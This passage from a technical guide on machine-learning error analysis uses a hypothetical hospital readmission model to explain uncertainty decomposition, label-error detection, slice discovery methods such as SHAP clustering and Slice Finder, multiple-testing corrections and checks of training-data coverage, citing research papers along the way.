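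Var(ŷ | x) = E_θ[Var(ŷ | x, θ)] + Var_θ(E[ŷ | x, θ])

Here θ is one of the trained models. The first term is the randomness each model predicts in the outcome, averaged over the models, and it estimates irreducible uncertainty. The second term is how much the models' average predictions differ, and it estimates reducible uncertainty.

If a model gives a yes/no outcome a probability of p, the implied variance is p(1 − p). The table below applies this formula to ten models under each of the three possible explanations for a hospital group's 30% error rate.

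| Explanation | The ten probabilities of return | Irreducible part | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in ten return by chance | 0.3 from every model | 0.21 | 0 |
| The models cannot represent the rule | 0.3 from every model | 0.21 | 0 |
| Too few rows to learn the rule | 1 from three models, 0 from seven | 0 | 0.21 |

In this idealised example, the split identifies the shortage of data but does not distinguish chance from a model limitation. A better model would remove all the error caused by the model limitation but none of the error caused by chance.

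### Bias that looks like noise

Jiménez and colleagues show why this happens when a model predicts a number. They consider networks that output both a predicted mean f̂(x) and a predicted variance σ̂²(x). Such a network learns its variance from the squared distances between outcomes and its own predictions. If the true mean is f(x) and the true noise variance is σ²(x), then on average

σ̂²(x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))²

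so the squared bias ends up in the noise estimate. For example, if a group of patients stays in hospital for ten days on average with a variance of 1, and the network predicts seven days, it will report a noise variance of 1 + 9 = 10. Someone reading that number would conclude that these patients' stays are unpredictable.

Jiménez and colleagues also object that researchers usually train every network in a deep ensemble on the same data, so the networks' disagreement does not measure the variance that comes from the training sample. If ten networks learn the same accidental pattern from the same 400 patients in group C, they will agree, and the estimate of reducible uncertainty will be close to zero.

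To measure what the estimates miss, they generated data from a known curve:

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise, with a noise variance of x⁴

For x below 0.4, the curve completes more than seven waves and there is almost no noise. Above 0.4, the curve is simple and the noise is large. The researchers drew x from a distribution that puts only about 18% of the points in the wavy part. They drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks with different starting weights on each, using these 200 networks as a reference for how much predictions really vary. They then compared the reference with a ten-network ensemble, averaging over five runs.

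| Average over the test points | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of predictions in the reference set | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Reducible variance according to the ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Size of the ensemble's bias | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Gap between estimated and true noise (standard deviation) | 0.235 | 0.122 |

The ensemble's variance estimate was about a sixth of the reference variance with 100 points and about a third with 500. In the wavy region, its predictions were systematically wrong, but it overestimated the noise and estimated little reducible uncertainty. The training points there lay on both sides of its flattened curve, much as they would if scattered by chance.

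Some of that bias shrank with more data, so it came partly from having too little data, as in the earlier ridge regression example. A hospital relying on this split would have decided against collecting more data in a region where it would have helped.

The missing variation from the choice of dataset seems to be the less serious of the two problems. Starting weights accounted for more of the variance than the choice of dataset at almost every test point, so the missing variation probably does not explain the whole gap. Jiménez and colleagues found a similar pattern when they divided 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each. The total variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the starting weights, and an ordinary ensemble estimated 0.0083. The choice of dataset may matter more for boosted trees, which have no random starting weights.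 Training each model on a different resample of the rows, the natural remedy, did not close the gap in these experiments.

The taxi experiment is less conclusive about bias. The ensemble's noise estimate, averaged over all trips, differed from the reference value by less than 1%, and the distortion was concentrated where the bias was high. But the reference value came from networks trained on all the data, so it would include any bias those networks still had.

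Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of reducible uncertainty as lower bounds. This is sensible for ensembles, because strong disagreement among members is evidence that predictions depend on the training run or the training data, while agreement is only weak evidence that nothing can be improved. But not every method gives a lower bound. With 100 training points, the Laplace approximation, a Bayesian technique, gave a reducible variance of 4.2, about a hundred times the reference value.

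### The case for splitting uncertainty

Defenders of these splits can answer that the terms were always relative to a model and a set of features. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls the division a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating both parts together, likewise allows for missing features. On this view, a high irreducible part means only that more rows of the same kind will not help. That would still be very useful to know, but bias undermines even this narrower claim, because with a biased model, error caused by a shortage of rows can be counted as noise.

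A better answer is to stop inferring reducible error from disagreement among models and to measure it against actual outcomes. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) writes the expected loss at a point as

total risk = Bayes risk + excess risk

where the Bayes risk is what the best possible prediction would still incur. *DEUP* (2021), short for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, estimates the excess directly. It takes the total risk from a second model that predicts the loss, like those described earlier, and subtracts a separate estimate of the noise. Biased predictions produce large held-out errors, so the bias counts as excess risk, where it belongs. Jiménez and colleagues themselves accept that methods of this kind are robust to bias.

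The noise estimate can be hard to obtain. Biologists can repeat an assay on the same material and see how much the results vary, but a hospital cannot repeat a patient's discharge to see how much the outcome varies. Without a noise estimate, *DEUP* uses the total predicted error as a pessimistic substitute, which is the same as the second-model difficulty score.

Even with a perfect estimate of excess risk, the hospital would know only whether the error is fixable, not how to fix it. In the chance scenario, the 30% error rate is all Bayes risk, so the excess is zero. The excess is the full 30% both in the scenario where the group needs more rows and in the one where it needs a different model.

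Some methods use the density of the data instead. According to *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025), they assign high irreducible uncertainty where many samples have conflicting labels and high reducible uncertainty where samples are few. This is a reasonable first guess, but a group can be both sparse and unpredictable, and a dense group can have conflicting labels because the model lacks a feature.

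Researchers now have better ways to check such claims. Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, released 13 partly synthetic datasets whose true outcome probabilities are known. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a simpler test. It replaces 10% to 50% of the training labels at random and measures how much the reducible part rises for each percentage increase in the irreducible part. This ratio would be near zero if the split were clean. A hospital could run this test on its own data before trusting any split.

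### Telling rare samples from noisy ones with extra data

More data of the right kind helps a model learn a rare sample, but not a mislabeled one. D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) based a test on this difference in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 so that 20% of the images had shuffled labels, 20% were atypical and 60% were typical. In one version, the atypical images appeared once and the typical ones twice. In another, the atypical images were the 20% with the lowest C-scores, meaning that models trained without them often misclassified them.

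The researchers then trained networks for 60 epochs and followed the probability that each picture's recorded label received. They compared three procedures:

- With no extra data, atypical and mislabelled pictures overlapped more and more, and by the end of training their probabilities could not tell them apart.
- With standard augmentation, which adds randomly flipped and cropped copies of every picture, the atypical pictures rose in the ranking while the mislabelled ones stayed at the bottom. Late in training the network began to memorise the wrong labels, and the two groups overlapped slightly again.
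- With targeted augmentation, which from the fourth epoch altered only the 20% of pictures with the lowest probabilities, the groups stayed apart throughout.

Targeted augmentation also raised test accuracy on the first version of CIFAR-10 to 83.1%, compared with 67.7% for standard augmentation and 60.7% for none. On CIFAR-100, it reached 48.8%, compared with 54.3% for standard augmentation.

The principle is sound, but D'souza and colleagues tested it on shuffled labels, which Seedat and colleagues later found to be the easiest kind of error to detect. D'souza and colleagues also show the separation in plots without giving a detection rate. The method needs a way to alter a sample without changing its label. Mirroring a photo of a horse does this, but changing a patient's blood pressure may change whether the patient returns. For hospital records, the closest equivalent is to collect data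 from more real patients of the same kind and retrain.

Later research has looked for the same distinction in ordinary training runs. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) finds that a network's uncertainty cannot reliably separate mislabelled images from hard but correctly labelled ones. The paper's method therefore also tracks whether the prediction matches the label during training. Predictions for mislabelled images mostly disagree with the label throughout, while those for hard, correctly labelled images alternate between matching it and not.

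Methods like this usually assume that networks learn correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later. *Toward Reliable Infant Pose Estimation* (2026) describes several detectors built on that pattern, including one that counts how many epochs a sample needs before the network classifies it correctly every time. But in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning arithmetic memorised wrong labels faster than correct ones at the start of training. The networks used full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole dataset, and a similar pattern appeared on MNIST. The paper suggests this happens because wrong labels can have a stronger influence on each update. Boosted trees also fit each new tree to all or most of the rows, so a hospital that uses them should check whether its model learns correct labels first before relying on that order.

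### Label errors first

The hospital should look for label errors first, because every later test relies on the labels. It should not do this by deleting the rows its models get wrong. If the audit's error rates also hold for cross-fitted predictions on the 20,000 training rows, that would remove about 2,200 rows, 1,440 of them from groups A, B and C. Suppose group B's errors are pure chance, so 30% of its patients return and the model predicts "no" for every patient in the group. Deleting the errors would then remove every group B patient who came back, and the next model would learn that group B patients never return.

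Planting some known errors is a safer way to set a cut-off. *DynClean* (2025), a method for cleaning text labels, gives some training samples a label that does not exist, trains a model, and flags real samples as mislabelled if they score as badly as the planted ones. With a yes/no outcome, the hospital could instead flip the labels of 200 randomly chosen training rows and see where they rank by loss. If most of them have a higher loss than 95% of the other rows, the top 5% of those other rows is a reasonable list for a person to check. The hospital should then restore the flipped labels. Random flips are easier to detect than real errors, so the share of planted errors found this way will overstate the share of real errors found.

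A small set of rechecked records gives a more realistic test. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) tunes detectors on samples that have both original and corrected labels. The hospital could have staff review a few hundred files, some with high scores and some picked at random, then check which score best identifies the mistakes they correct.

The audit set should get the same treatment, and reviewing only the model's apparent errors would make the model look too good. Group A has 150 apparent errors among 500 audit patients. If reviewers found that 50 of those labels were wrong, the error rate would seem to fall from 30% to 20%. But some of the 350 apparent successes may also have wrong labels, which would make them errors. If reviewers checked a random 50 of these and found two wrong labels, they could expect about 14 among all 350, and the corrected error rate would be about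 114 in 500, or 23%.

After correcting the labels, the hospital should retrain the model and score every patient again. The new scores can show where to investigate, but they still cannot explain any one patient's error. The hospital can learn much more from a group of similar patients, because it can measure the group's error rate, number of training rows, and learning curve.

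## Grouping hard samples by their features

After the hospital scores and ranks its 10,000 audit patients, it must work out what the patients near the top have in common and describe it in a way other people can apply. "Over 75, admitted as an emergency, at least two earlier stays" is a useful description because a doctor can question it and a database search can find every patient who fits it.

The basic procedure is short:

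1. Take the hardest few per cent of the held-out cases, for instance the top 1,000 audit patients.
2. Represent each case by a list of numbers.
3. Cluster the lists, so that similar cases end up together.
4. Describe each cluster by the range of values its members have on a few features.

The second step involves the most choice. Raw features are the easiest to explain, but they have the same problem with distance as neighbour scores, and an irrelevant feature counts as much as one that determines the outcome. For images and text, the usual choice is an embedding, the list of numbers that a hidden layer of a neural network computes for an input.

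A third option is to use SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features that produced it. Suppose the model's average output is a log-odds of −2.0. For one patient, age adds 0.6, earlier stays add 0.9 and a normal blood test subtracts 0.3. The total is −0.8, which is a 31% chance of return. SHAP values put every feature on the same scale and are near zero for features the model ignores, so patients cluster together when features contributed to their predictions in similar ways. However, SHAP values can't reveal a feature the model should have used. If errors are concentrated in one ward but the model ignores the ward, the ward's SHAP value is zero for every patient.

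### Clustering by SHAP values

Lavi and colleagues apply this procedure to the cases with the highest Trajectory-based Difficulty Scores. They reduce each case's SHAP values to five numbers with principal component analysis, which replaces many columns with a few combinations that keep as much of the variation as possible. They then sort the cases into four clusters with k-means, which starts from four centres, assigns each case to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. They describe each cluster by its five most important features, giving an interval for each numeric feature and a set of allowed values for each categorical one.

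K-means set to find four clusters returns four even if the data don't contain four kinds of failure. A common way to choose the number of clusters is the silhouette score. For each case, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), so a case with a = 1 and b = 4 scores 0.75, and a case midway between two clusters scores 0. The hospital could try every number of clusters from 2 to 20 and keep the one with the highest average score.

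Lavi and colleagues give two examples. One comes from a standard dataset of house prices in California, where each row is a block of homes. These are the ranges for the cluster with the largest error:

| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Median income ($10,000s) | 1.675 to 4.175 |
| People per household | 1.63 to 2.49 |
| House age (years) | 16 to 49 |
| Rooms per household | 2.85 to 5.49 |
| Bedrooms per household | 1.0 to 1.2 |
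| Population | 391 to 2,223 |
| Latitude | 33.34 to 34.61 |
| Longitude | −119.83 to −117.35 |

Lavi and colleagues identify these as blocks in the Los Angeles area. This is helpful because someone who knows the city might think of something the eight features leave out. But the rectangle is about 230 km wide and 140 km high, stretching from Santa Barbara to Riverside, so it only loosely describes where the errors are.

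The other example predicts whether intensive-care patients survive, using data from their first 24 hours in the unit:

| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Age | 54 to 85 |
| Days in hospital before intensive care | 0 to 4.84 |
| Risk of death in the unit, from a standard severity score | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| Lowest systolic blood pressure (two versions, same range) | 59 to 108 |
| Lowest oxygen saturation (%) | 75 to 98 |
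| Lowest temperature (°C) | 34.9 to 36.9 |
| Lowest heart rate | 52 to 101 |
| Blood pH | 7.25 to 7.45 |
| Elective surgery | No |
| Intubated | No or yes |
| Motor response on the coma scale | 1 to 6 |

The last two rows exclude nobody, because patients are either intubated or not and the motor scale runs from 1 to 6. The risk of death is probably the most informative row. If the severity score is about right, between 16% and 34% of these patients die, and a model with no better information will be wrong about many of them. The cluster may therefore be mostly patients whose outcome really is uncertain.

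Both lists contain more than the five features the method is supposed to use, and Lavi and colleagues do not report the error rate among everyone who fits either list. At every ensemble size, when they used such ranges to choose new training rows, the final test error was higher on average than when they used the score alone. One possible reason is that the ranges are loose.

A better description would use only features on which the cluster differs from the other cases. For a numeric feature, the usual measure of this difference is Cohen's d, which is the cluster's average minus the other cases' average, divided by the standard deviation. If patients in the cluster average 78 years old, the others average 66 and the standard deviation is 15, d is 0.8. The description can omit a feature with a d near zero, even if its range within the cluster is narrow.

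### Trees, searches and embeddings

A shallow decision tree produces rules directly. The hospital would fit it to all 10,000 audit patients to predict their difficulty scores. Three levels of yes/no questions give at most eight groups. Because the tree is fitted to easy patients as well as hard ones, each group's average difficulty score includes everyone who fits its rule. This makes a tree a good first method to try on tabular data.

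*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) points out that a decision tree can miss groups that overlap. Suppose emergency admissions and dialysis patients are both hard for the model, and some patients are in both groups. If the tree first splits on age, it spreads both groups across its branches and may not produce a simple rule for either.

Their tool, Slice Finder, can also search through combinations of feature values. It starts with single conditions, such as "emergency admission", and adds a further condition only to groups that it has not already flagged. To be flagged, a group must differ significantly from the rest of the data and have a large enough effect size,

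φ = √2 × (L₁ − L₀) / √(v₁ + v₀)

where L₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance of the loss inside the group, and L₀ and v₀ are those outside it. Group A has an error rate of 30%, and all other audit patients together have 10.8%, so φ is about 0.49, a medium effect by the usual rule of thumb.

The number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 features of five values each, there are 100 single conditions, 4,750 pairs and 142,500 triples. Another tool, SliceLine, keeps a running list of the worst groups, scored by weighing size against errors. SliceLine can drop a group early if neither it nor any of its subgroups could make the list, according to *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025). Setting a minimum group size also reduces the search. In an experiment with electricity data, *AutoSlicer* (2022) cut the number of candidate groups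 by 58% with a minimum of 50 cases, and by a further 33% with a minimum of 100.

Chung and colleagues tested the three approaches on synthetic data, in which they created hard groups by flipping each label in those groups with a 50% chance. The combination search recovered these groups more accurately than the tree did, and K-means did much worse than both. On real data, the K-means clusters had average effect sizes of around zero, since similar cases are not necessarily hard. The combination search is therefore preferable when the columns are few and meaningful, groups may overlap, and there are enough cases to test many candidates. SHAP clustering makes more sense when there are dozens of correlated columns and no short combination stands out.

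Images and free text may have no meaningful columns to search, so hard samples have to be grouped by their embeddings. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on datasets with known hard groups. One dataset has photos of land birds and water birds, and the hard cases are birds in front of the wrong background. For each known group, the researchers took the best-matching cluster and checked its ten most typical members. With a standard network, an average of 5% of these members belonged to the group when the clusters came from K-means, and 53% when they came from Domino, which also takes the model's errors into account. But only 5% of all the members of Domino's clusters belonged to the known groups, so someone who looked only at the ten typical photos would have greatly overestimated how well the cluster matched the group.

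K-means did little better on the other three datasets, getting 5% to 20% right. Konforti and colleagues suggest that it fails because it ignores which pictures the model got wrong. Selecting the hard cases before clustering supplies some of that information, so the result is weaker evidence against SHAP clusters than it looks. Konforti and colleagues' method got 78% to 100% right, but it needs a special network that first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's size, and concept labels to train that network.

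Embedding clusters have no names, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Metadata* that clinicians may not be able to tell what a cluster represents. Their method instead predicts named attributes, such as age band or image quality, from each medical image and groups the images by those attributes. This seems the better choice if someone has to act on the result, although it can only find groups that the chosen attributes describe.

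### Measuring everyone inside the ranges

Ranges drawn around hard patients can also include many easy ones. Suppose the hospital's clustering finds a cluster of group A patients, and the ranges around it cover all 500 group A patients in the audit set, plus 700 patients from the easy majority. The model makes 150 errors on group A, a rate of 30%, and about 35 on the other 700. The error rate inside the ranges is then 185 in 1,200, or 15%, which is only slightly higher than the 11% outside.

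A range may seem narrow but exclude few patients. If each of five ranges includes 80% of all patients and the features are unrelated, 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the hospital's patients fit all five. Narrowing the ranges excludes members of the cluster. If each range covers the middle 90% of the cluster's values, only about 59% of the cluster fits all five, again assuming unrelated features. The hospital should try several widths and report, for each, how many patients fit, how many errors occur among them, and the error rate for all other patients.

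With images, the equivalent check is to find new pictures that match the description. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 groups of photos on which an object detector did badly, and asked them to describe where the detector fails. They then collected up to 40 photos matching each description and measured the detector's accuracy on them. Descriptions were more often correct when the photos came from a slice-discovery method than when they were a random sample of errors. But descriptions that fitted more of the photos in a group were no more likely to be correct. People also often described the same group differently.

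In *VibE*, Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven engineers who build vision models and found that they seldom tested their ideas about a group of samples before changing the model or the data. One engineer noticed that the burger photos a food detector handled badly all had other food in the background, including bread and fries, but could not tell whether the bread, the fries or both caused the errors. Comparing the detector's accuracy on burgers with bread, burgers with fries and burgers alone would help to identify the cause.

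### Fresh data and the number of groups searched

A group found by searching for high error rates tends to look worse on the data searched than it really is. If 1,000 separate groups of 100 patients each had a true error rate of 11.75%, the worst would typically show about 23 errors by chance alone, about twice the true rate. A hospital that searches thousands of feature combinations and reports the worst one will therefore find a high error rate even if the model is equally accurate for every group.

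It is best to find groups on one part of the audit set and measure their error rates on another. For an error rate p measured on n patients, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Group | Audit patients | Error rate | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 30% | 2.0 points | 26% to 34% |
| B | 2,000 | 30% | 1.0 point | 28% to 32% |
| C | 200 | 30% | 3.2 points | 24% to 36% |

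All three rates are well above that of the rest of the hospital, but the true rates may differ from each other. The gap between A and C, for example, could be as large as 7 points in either direction. These figures also assume that the hospital defined the groups before looking at the errors. If it used half the audit set to find the groups, the other half would contain only about 100 group C patients, and the standard error would rise to 4.6 points. A rate of 30% would still be clearly above average, but 18% would not.

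If several groups reach the final check, the hospital still needs to correct for multiple tests, even on fresh data. With eight tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the eight groups would need a p-value below 0.05/8, or about 0.006. The number of tests includes only the groups tested on the fresh data. If the hospital also uses the discovery data as evidence, it has to count every combination it searched.

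The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and allows a small share, q, of the reported groups to be false. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times q/m, and reports every group up to that point. With 40 candidates and q = 10%, the limits are 0.0025 for the smallest p-value, 0.005 for the next, and so on.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested an alternative that uses decoys. Shuffling a yes/no property among the test examples creates a fake group of the same size that has nothing to do with the errors. If 5% of decoys exceed some gap in error rates, about two of 40 real candidates should exceed it by chance. If ten real candidates do, roughly a fifth of them are probably false. The decoy method is easy to explain, but Benjamini–Hochberg worked better. In one set of simulations with no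 real patterns, the decoy method reported at least one false pattern 8.5% of the time even after a check on fresh data, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

Repantis and colleagues also ran SliceLine on two question-answering benchmarks. It found groups with high error rates on both, but none of the properties they tested there survived either correction. But the samples had only 150 and 115 questions, and in simulations at these sizes, the decoy procedure confirmed a real gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. A failed check on so little data doesn't rule out a real gap, so a hospital that finds a suspicious group of 40 patients should collect more cases before dismissing it.

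### Discovered groups in chest X-rays

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They trained a network to recognise an enlarged heart, using a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays. They clustered 22,263 validation images with a simplified version of Domino, using embeddings from a general image model and the network's predictions. They then assigned 22,281 test images to the resulting 15 groups and compared each group with all other images, applying a Bonferroni correction.

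Accuracy in the 15 groups ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 and differed significantly from the rest in 11 of them. Groups based on recorded attributes such as age, sex and camera position had a narrower range, 0.80 to 0.94, and 8 of 17 differed significantly. The discovery method therefore found larger gaps than the standard audit, and these gaps persisted on images not used to form the groups.

Accuracy is hard to compare across groups because it depends heavily on the share of images showing an enlarged heart, which ranged from 8% to 61%. In the worst group, the network flagged 98% of the enlarged hearts but also 98% of the normal ones, so its accuracy of 0.61 was the same as answering "yes" every time. In a group made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the network detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts, yet its accuracy of 0.89 would rank that group among the better ones.

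Bissoto and colleagues argue that prevalence cannot explain all the differences between groups, because the share of enlarged hearts detected also ranged from 10% to 98%. Their clustering method weakens this argument. It uses the network's predictions, so it tends to put images with a "yes" prediction together, and in such a group the network detects nearly every enlarged heart but also labels nearly every normal heart as enlarged. A fairer measure is how often the network gives an enlarged heart a higher score than a normal one. On that measure, only the worst group differed significantly from the rest, although small groups make such differences hard to detect.

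The hospital should therefore list each group's return rate next to its error rate. A model that always predicts "no" has a 30% error rate on a group where 30% of patients return and a 5% error rate on a group where 5% return. Its error rate is six times higher on the first group, even though it is equally uninformative about both.

Bissoto and colleagues described each group by comparing the recorded attributes of samples inside and outside it, keeping only significant differences above a minimum size. Camera position and medical devices explained many groups, but others remained unexplained. Two groups with similar descriptions, both mostly side views of the chest, differed by 6 points in accuracy, so the records evidently omit something that affects the network's accuracy.

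### Testing whether a cluster belongs together

Even a group with a reliably high error rate may mix unrelated problems. To test for this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, clustered samples that a network had got wrong, retrained the network on 85% of one cluster, and measured the gain in accuracy on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. If the samples in a cluster share one underlying fault, the gain should be much larger on the remaining 15% than on the other clusters.

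| Dataset | Gain on the same cluster | Gain on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 67% | 21% |
| Steering angles from road images | 87% | 19% |
| Android malware | 81% | 32% |
| Film reviews | 79% | 16% |

The difference is large on all four datasets, though each row averages only three randomly chosen clusters. The clusters came from DBSCAN, which was chosen as the best of several clustering methods. DBSCAN groups points in dense regions and can leave isolated cases out. On the film reviews, it had a silhouette score of 0.91, against 0.17 for K-means, so the result may not hold for K-means clusters.

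A more serious limitation is that every sample in these clusters was an error. If group B's errors are again pure chance and the model always predicts "no", the 600 audit errors are exactly the patients who returned. Retraining on 510 of them would make the model predict "yes" for group B, so it would get the remaining 90 right and appear perfect. But it would now be wrong about the 1,400 who stayed at home, raising the group's error rate from 30% to 70%. The test shows that errors in a cluster have something in common, but showing that fixing them helps requires a test on everyone in the group.

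The clusters should also stay similar when the method is rerun. When Konforti and colleagues ran Domino on pictures of digit pairs with five random seeds, an average of 14% of its clusters belonged to the known hard groups, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. The clusters also depend on the embedding. Bissoto and colleagues repeated their analysis with embeddings from a model trained on biomedical images and found similar gaps in accuracy but different groups. Four of the 15 groups were linked to lung diseases, compared with none in the original analysis.

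To check this, the hospital could repeat the clustering with ten seeds and match each cluster to the most similar one in every other run. A simple measure of similarity is the number of patients in both clusters divided by the number in at least one. Two clusters of 120 and 110 patients that share 100 score 100/130, or 0.77. Because difficulty scores change when the model is retrained, some of the runs should use a retrained model. It is worth investigating clusters that keep most of their members across runs, but probably not those that appear in only two of the ten.

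## Checking whether a hard group is under-represented

The hospital now knows which groups its model fails on and can check whether the training data contained enough patients from those groups. The hospital should do this without using the model's errors, since it is trying to explain those errors.

### Counts and shares

The simplest check divides a group's share of the training data by its share of use.

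| Group | Training rows | Share of training | Share of use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 2% | 5% | 0.4 |
| B | 4,000 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| C | 400 | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| Everyone else | 15,200 | 76% | 73% | 1.04 |

Group A would have 1,000 rows if the training data matched the hospital's use, but it has only 400. Group C is rare but not under-represented relative to use. The hospital estimated the shares of use from 10,000 audit patients, so the true ratio of actual to expected rows is probably between 0.37 and 0.44 for A and between 0.88 and 1.16 for C.

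A group can have a ratio of 1 and still have too few rows. If the hospital doubled its whole training set, every ratio would stay the same, but group C would have 800 rows instead of 400. *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) therefore treats the relative and absolute measures separately. In its example, patients with moderate illness have a representation rate of 0.30, compared with 1.00 for patients with mild illness, and the moderate group has only 150 rows, below a required minimum of 200. The representation rate compares groups with each other and ignores how often each group appears in use, so it would be the same for A and C.

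### Searching for thin combinations

A large group can still contain combinations of features with hardly any rows. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) presents a method to find all combinations with fewer than a set number of rows. If there are too few widowed Hispanic people, there are also too few widowed Hispanic women, so the method lists only the broadest combinations that fall short.

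They tried it on records of 6,889 criminal defendants, using sex, age band, race and marital status. Each value on its own had more than ten rows, but 65 of the broadest combinations of values had fewer than ten, and 19 of these involved only two features. The data included just two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had reoffended several times.

The minimum is hard to choose. Asudeh and colleagues cite a rule from survey research that each minor subgroup needs 20 to 50 samples. In their test, they trained a decision tree with 0 to 80 Hispanic women in the data. Accuracy for Hispanic women was below 50% with none and improved more slowly after about 40, while overall accuracy stayed at 76%. But they tested on only 20 women, so each one changed the accuracy by 5 percentage points, and the slowdown could easily start at a different number. All three hospital groups, including group A, would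 meet the survey rule.

A group needs fewer rows of its own if it resembles the rest of the data. When Asudeh and colleagues removed all women of "other races" from the training data, accuracy for those women was 39%. Accuracy for men of "other races" was 59% when they were the group removed, apparently because those men were more like the people who remained.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed up to 100% of a disadvantaged group from training in seven datasets and left the test sets unchanged. Under-representation contributed less to discrimination than people usually assume. Labels biased against the group could be far more harmful when combined with features that reveal group membership. The experiments measured unfairness between groups, not one group's error rate, but the result is a good reason not to attribute group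 A's errors to its ratio of 0.4 without further evidence.

The search can also return far too many combinations. A dataset with only 20 rows and 20 yes/no features can have 184,776 thin combinations if those with fewer than 11 rows count as thin. Stopping at two or three features is more practical. In a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 features, Asudeh and colleagues found several thousand thin combinations, but fewer than 40 of them had two features. Someone also has to remove impossible combinations, such as pregnant men, and divide numeric features into bands.

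### Distance to the nearest training samples

A distance measure can use numeric features without splitting them into bands. The hospital would rescale each feature to a standard deviation of 1, then find the distance from each audit patient to, say, the fifth-nearest training patient. It would do the same for each training patient and compare the two sets of distances. If 5% of training patients have a distance above 1.2 but 40% of group A's audit patients do, group A lies in a sparse part of the training data.

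Chemists and materials scientists use similar checks to estimate a model's applicability domain, the region where its predictions are reliable. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library for molecules, includes 11 of these checks. Some draw a boundary around the training data, which can enclose a lot of empty space. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of points arranged in a ring, where the smallest convex boundary includes the empty middle.

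Du, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Origins of Universal Machine Learning Force-Field Errors in Multicomponent Materials*, studied models that predict a material's energy and the forces on its atoms, using 7,599 simulated materials that each mix many elements. For nine models, they measured how far the surroundings of each material's atoms were from the most similar surroundings in the training data. Depending on the model, the median force error was 1.59 to 2.49 times higher in the farthest quarter of materials than in the nearest quarter. Energy error was almost unrelated to distance, with rank correlations between −0.12 and 0.11. Distance can therefore predict error for one outcome but not for another on the same cases.

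Force errors also varied widely between materials at similar distances from the training data, partly because distance does not show the direction of a difference. Where two atoms were closer together than is typical in the training data, force errors were 1.81 to 1.95 times as high as where they were farther apart by the same amount. A hospital might likewise find more errors for patients with unusually low blood pressure than for those with unusually high blood pressure.

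Cases similar to the training data can also be hard. *Assessing the Generalizability of Machine Learning and Physics-Based Methods with DNA-Encoded Libraries* reports how well a model predicted which molecules bind to each of three proteins. Performance fell as molecules became less like the training set. But even for molecules built entirely from parts in the training set, average precision was 0.902 for one protein and 0.380 for another. Some of that gap may reflect how many molecules bind to each protein, because average precision depends on how common positive cases are.

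All these checks need a sample of the cases the model will be used on. Kretschmer, Seipp and colleagues (2025) used 718,097 known molecules of biological interest as a substitute in *Coverage bias in small molecule machine learning*, and mapped ten popular training sets against a random sample of them. Most of the training sets had no molecules in large areas of the map. Researchers often test models trained on such sets with molecules whose core structures are absent from the training data, but almost all of those test molecules still had a fairly close relative in it. A model could therefore pass that test and still fail in the missing areas. Kretschmer and colleagues also warn that their two-dimensional maps can reveal gaps but cannot prove that a training set has none.

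Distance becomes less informative as the number of features grows. If d features are independent, normally distributed and scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two random patients has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). The standard deviation of the distance itself is about 1/√(2d) of its mean, which is 10% with 50 features and 5% with 200. A patient who is four standard deviations above average on one feature is typically 58% farther from the training patients than an ordinary patient with five features, but only 2% farther with 200. Real features are correlated, which makes the problem milder, but it still makes sense to measure distance on the few features that matter most to the prediction.

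### Density models and learned features

A patient can be close to one stray training row in an otherwise empty region. A density estimate handles this better because it takes account of all the rows nearby. Schultz and colleagues place a small bump over each training row, add up the bumps, and calculate

dissimilarity = 1 − (density at the new case / highest density at any training row)

The result is 0 in the most crowded part of the data and 1 where no bump reaches.

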